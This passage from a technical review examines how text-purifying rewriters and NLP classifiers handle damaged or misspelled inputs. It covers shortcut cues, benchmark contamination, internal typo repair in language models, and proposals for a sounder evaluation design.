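RTE was harder than MNLI. Without nouns, the four open models kept 29% to 40% of their above-chance performance on RTE, and GPT-4o kept 48%. The two OLMo models kept 44% and 56% on QNLI. Performance on SST-2 fell only slightly, as expected when a few words of praise or blame determine the answer.

For MRPC, the paper gives results only for fine-tuned classifiers. RoBERTa's score fell from 88.1 to 79.6 without nouns and to 75.2 with shuffled words. The paper calls this score F1, but it looks like accuracy, because RoBERTa scored 31.6 when given only one of the two sentences, and 31.6 is the percentage of non-paraphrases in the test set. If so, always answering "paraphrase" would score 68.4, only 6.8 points below the score with shuffled words.

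The row for numbers shows that if a typing-error corrector deleted every number in MNLI, these two models would lose only 2% or 3% of their above-chance performance, while on ANLI they would lose about 30%. MNLI is therefore a poor test of the harm that correctors do to numbers.

Part of the lost accuracy came from a shift towards one label. When nouns were removed, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same label to 87% of MNLI pairs, up from 52%. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis corrected for such shifts by subtracting each label's average score over the whole test set. This reduced GPT-4o's loss on MNLI from 28.2 to 20.9 points without restoring any of the missing words. A user whose interface returns label probabilities could try the same correction on misspelled texts, though this experiment didn't test that. Part of a rewriter's gain may come from the same effect, if the rewritten text looks normal enough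 for the model to stop favouring one label.

### Shortcuts or memory

The surviving accuracy has two obvious explanations. The model may have been trained on the test items and recognise what is left of them, or the remaining words may predict the label on their own. People who wrote contradictions for MNLI often used "not" or "never", and a simple classifier given only the hypothesis labels 54.3% of the pairs correctly.

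Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found little sign that the models relied on memory. They searched the public training data of OLMo 2, the predecessor of the OLMo models they tested, for 13-word sequences from the test items. The data contained the premises of 72% of items in the first round of ANLI but only 21% in MNLI, although MNLI was the more robust of the two. They also made 80 comparisons between items with and without a matching premise. Seven showed a reliable difference, some in each direction, and chance alone would produce about four.

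The evidence for shortcuts is stronger. Removing the nouns lowered OLMo 3 32B's accuracy by 7.5 points less on items that the hypothesis-only classifier got right than on the others. Removing the premise produced a difference of 18.1 points. When only nouns and verbs remained, accuracy instead fell more on the items the classifier got right, because "not" and "never" were gone. But only three of the eight models showed this full pattern on MNLI, and none of the four commercially hosted models did.

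The most direct test used 368 new items, with premises from Wikipedia pages written after 1 September 2026. Two language models outside the experiment wrote most of the hypotheses, 168 in the style of MNLI and 148 under instructions to avoid the best-known cues. The other 52 items paired sentences from different versions of an article. Volunteers labelled each item without seeing the intended answer, and only items whose labels matched it were kept. The table shows what percentage of its above-chance performance each model kept without nouns.

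| Model | MNLI | New, MNLI style | New, without cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 27B | 63 | 72 | 47 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70 | 75 | 57 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 68 | 73 | 54 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47 | 54 | 45 |
| GPT-4o | 56 | 60 | 51 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 | 53 | 49 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36 | 52 | 37 |
| Grok 4.7 | 43 | 50 | 42 |

All eight models did better on new items written in the same style as MNLI, whereas their robustness should have disappeared there if memory explained it. The new items are also easier, so this doesn't prove that memory plays no part. Several gaps between the last two columns are small enough to be chance, and the models were all tested on the same items, so their agreement is weaker evidence than eight independent tests would be. The reversal is more convincing, since the seven models tested with only nouns and verbs remaining kept 12 to 26 percentage points more on the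 items without cues.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis conclude that robustness on familiar entailment benchmarks reflects shortcuts rather than memorisation. They acknowledge that the hosted models may have memorised MNLI, since their training data are unknown.

They also found a third source of surviving accuracy, which is that models can often answer without the evidence passage. On BioASQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about biomedical research, the models kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance AUC with no passage, probably because they already knew many of the answers. BoolQ also pairs yes-or-no questions with passages, so tests of purification on it need a condition without the passage.

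### Recalling a sentence instead of repairing it

None of these experiments includes a rewriter, so applying their results to purification is an inference. Shortcuts can make accuracy overstate or understate how much meaning a rewriter has recovered. If a rewriter garbles the nouns in an MNLI pair but keeps "never", the classifier may still predict the correct label. If it changes "she never married" to "she remained single", it keeps the meaning but removes a cue, so accuracy may fall.

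Memory could matter more for a rewriter than for a classifier. Chen and colleagues describe an ideal purifier that receives a damaged text $z$ and weighs each possible original $x$ by

$$p(x\mid z)\propto p(x)\,p(z\mid x)$$

This is the noisy-channel rule for spelling correction applied to a whole text. Take the invented sentence "The chef served hame with red cabbage". "Ham" and "hare" are each one letter away, and ham is the more common dish. A rewriter that wasn't trained on the sentence will probably output "ham". If the original was about hare and appeared many times in the training data, $p(x)$ is higher for "hare" and the rewriter restores it. This counts as a successful repair on a benchmark, but the rewriter would get the word wrong in a stranger's email.

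Some benchmark texts occur in training data. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) describes a search for exact copies of GLUE test inputs in C4, a large collection of web pages. According to *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023), the share of inputs found ranged from under 2% to over 50%, depending on the task. *GLaM* (2021) reports some overlap with its model's training data for 152 of the 277 RTE items and 3,013 of the 3,270 BoolQ items.

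Suppose a rewriter correctly restored 95% of texts it had seen and 65% of new ones (both rates are invented). If it had seen 55% of the texts, as in RTE for that model, its measured rate would be 81.5%, but a user with new texts would get 65%. A model that has seen a text can't necessarily recite it.

Some evidence points against verbatim recall of the test items. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis hid one content word in each item and asked Qwen3.8 27B to supply it. When the word didn't occur elsewhere in the item, the model supplied the exact word in 13.6% of SST-2 items, 27.5% of MRPC items and 32.4% of RTE items. A model that had memorised SST-2 would have supplied far more of the missing words. When the word could also occur in the other sentence of the pair, the rate on MRPC rose to 70.1%, mostly through copying. A rewriter that sees both texts can copy in the same way.

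Hao, Amooie and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reliably Correct Errors in Low-Resource ASR?*, used GPT-5.1 to correct West Frisian speech-recognition transcripts, including transcripts of text that no model could have seen. The unseen text came from a storybook with no electronic version and from 100 sentences that a native speaker wrote for the study. Correction lowered the word error rate from 21.1% to 13.8% on recordings of this text and from 13.5% to 8.9% on a public dataset. Both are reductions of about a third, so memorisation can't have contributed much to the improvement on the public dataset.

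Familiar names and facts may be a bigger problem than familiar sentences. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning or Recalling?*, had language models repair damaged tables. In one table of American hospitals, nearly every error replaced a character with an x. The researchers also made copies of the tables with invented names, keeping the errors in the same positions. The accompanying table gives DeepSeek-V4-Pro's F1 for repairs in the columns that name or locate a hospital, or that identify a film and its makers.

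| Table | Original | Newer real records | Invented names from English words | Invented names from syllables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| Films | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

Higher scores on the newer records suggest that the model knew the hospitals and films rather than the benchmark's rows. Part of the fall in accuracy is unavoidable, because nobody can work out a missing letter in an arbitrary name. But accuracy also fell where the possible answers were still in the text. In 190 rows, three consecutive years replaced the film's year, and the middle one was usually correct. DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the right year for 91% of real films but 18% of films with names made from English words.

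MRPC and RTE consist largely of news about real people and places, so a rewriter's success on them may overstate how well it would do on letters full of private names.

A model's knowledge can also lead it to damage a correct text. When Yang and colleagues deliberately assigned films the wrong director, commercial models given the ordinary prompt changed 68% to 100% of the names towards the real credits. When told to rely on the table, they still changed up to 40%. The premise in an entailment task may also be false, and a rewriter that corrects it can change the label.

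### Repair inside the classifier

Language models also recover from many errors without help, and using an outside cleaner to fix errors the classifier already tolerates has no benefit.

In *Word Form Matters*, Wei, Gao and colleagues (2025) compared the vector for the last piece of a scrambled word with the vector for the intact word at each layer of three Llama models. The similarity started low and rose through the layers. With a quarter of the inner letters scrambled, it was close to perfect by the final layer, but with all of them scrambled it reached only about 0.5. Hiding the surrounding words made little difference, so the models seem to have relied mainly on the letters. The test covered only words of at least ten letters, which contain more clues to their identity than short words do.

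The experiments in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* looked for the parts of a model that do this work. Ten models had to name a word from its definition, such as "cygnet" for "a young swan". A neuron here is one output of a layer's internal processing step. The researchers scored each neuron $n$ by

$$\Delta_n=s_n^{\text{typo}}-\max(s_n^{\text{clean}},\,s_n^{\text{split}})$$

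where $s_n$ is its average activity. The "split" texts have correct spelling but as many tokens as the misspelled ones, which separates the effect of a typo from that of extra tokens. They then switched off the highest-scoring 0.5% of neurons in three Gemma 2 models.

| Model | Clean | One typo | Clean, neurons off | One typo, neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 100% | 86% | 84% | 73% |
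| Gemma 2 9B | 100% | 93% | 93% | 90% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 95% | 96% | 91% |

Each model could answer the definitions when they were clean, and each typo altered the most important token. Even so, the largest model lost only five points. In all three models, switching off the neurons reduced accuracy on clean text at least as much as on misspelled text, so these neurons probably help with reading in general. Switching off random neurons changed accuracy by at most three points.

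Some models also cope with much heavier damage. *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* inserted an invisible character after every character of GSM8K problems, which breaks every word into single letters. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Clean | One insertion per character | Most a cleaner can gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B, no reasoning | 94.1 | 43.4 | 50.7 |
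| Qwen3 235B, no reasoning | 94.8 | 66.3 | 28.5 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 96.3 | 82.2 | 14.1 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 94.4 | 88.5 | 5.9 |

Splitting the words into letters without adding noise did much less harm, lowering Qwen3 32B's accuracy only from 95.6% to 93.0%. When the models wrote out a clean version of the problem, they produced whole words rather than copying letter by letter. The researchers take this as a sign that the models had already recovered the meaning internally.

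A program that deletes invisible characters would restore the clean text for all four models, but accuracy would rise by 51 points for one model and only six for another. A rewriter that achieved the same gains but lowered accuracy on clean text by one point would break even when about 2% of inputs were damaged for the first model and about 14% for the second.

The cleaner doesn't make fewer mistakes when the classifier has less accuracy to recover. Suppose it repairs 70% of damaged texts, puts a wrong word into 10% and leaves the rest alone, and that every repair makes the classifier's answer right and every wrong word makes it wrong. A weak classifier that gets 60 of 100 damaged texts right gains 28 correct answers and loses six. A strong one that gets 95 right gains three or four and loses nine or ten. In practice, the strong classifier would probably do even worse, because the texts it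 still gets wrong, such as those with a changed number, are likely to be hard for the cleaner too.

It would therefore be better to clean only the texts that the classifier will misread. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, tested whether a model's internal state reveals which texts these are. They gave five models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, questions damaged by deleting words, replacing them with function words, scrambling letters or adding irrelevant sentences. They tested only question answering, so their results do not cover entailment, paraphrase or sentiment tasks. Scrambling letters did less harm than deleting or replacing words.

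A probe, a simple classifier trained to predict wrong answers from the model's state at the last token after its first layer, had a mean ROC-AUC of 0.78, where guessing would give 0.5. Among the 10% of inputs with the highest risk scores, the model got 58% to 77% wrong, and these made up 16% to 33% of all its wrong answers.

The probe may partly measure how badly damaged a text is, since this result combines lightly and heavily corrupted texts. It may also pick out questions that the model would get wrong even without corruption. Neither possibility matters much to someone choosing which inputs to check, but both weaken the claim that the state shows whether internal repair will succeed. The probe needs the model's internal states, so it is not a black-box defence.

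Garg and Beck traced the repair by replacing parts of the damaged run's internal state with those from the clean run. In early layers, replacements at the damaged words had the most effect. In later layers, the effect moved to the undamaged words and finally to the last token. They also trained a small model only on clean number sequences. It still predicted the next number 94.9% of the time with 10% of the numbers set to zero, and 67.0% with 30% set to zero. However, a regular sequence repeats its rule many times, which a short review or premise does not.

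Models may achieve some of their success on natural language without repairing the text. In one damaged science question, "George wants to warm his hands quickly by rubbing them" became "an wants to warm or a the by rubbing them". The answer choices remained intact, so a model could still pick "dry palms" from general knowledge.

### A sounder test

A better evaluation would start with texts written after both the classifier and the rewriter were trained, or texts from sources that were never online. It would also need enough texts to measure the effect. If a defence changes one answer in ten, an evaluation needs about 2,000 items to have an 80% chance of detecting a net gain of two percentage points. With 368 items, the gain would have to be nearly five points for the same chance of detection.

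The experimenter would then run the same items through the classifier, clean and damaged, with and without the defence, using the same attack each time. An attacker should also be allowed to search for inputs that fool the defended system. For entailment, running the classifier without the premise shows how many labels it can predict from the hypothesis alone. To measure the effect of familiarity, the experimenter can replace real names with invented ones, as Yang and colleagues did, while keeping the damage in the same places.

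Matched pairs of test items make shortcuts less useful. One premise could state that a ferry carried 48 passengers and the other that it carried 84, both with the hypothesis "Fewer than 50 passengers were aboard". Each premise would also contain a typo elsewhere for the rewriter to repair. If a pair counts as correct only when both labels are right, a classifier that ignores the premise always fails, as does a rewriter that changes one number to the other.

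Accuracy doesn't measure whether the rewriter kept the meaning of a particular text. To check that, people have to compare the original with the rewrite, without seeing the label or the classifier's answer, and mark changes to names, numbers, negation and tone. The researcher can then count how many recovered labels came from texts that kept their meaning, and should also count the texts that got worse. Hao and colleagues report that GPT-5.1 improved 54.9% of the sentences in their new recordings and degraded 7.5%, which is more informative than the average error rate alone.

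The rewriter should receive the text without the task, the label names or an instruction to get the label right, because with these it can choose a label before it repairs the text. In at least one condition, it should repair the two halves of a pair separately, so the experimenter can see how much it copies from one to the other. The same model should also label the damaged texts directly, to check that rewriting is worth the extra step.
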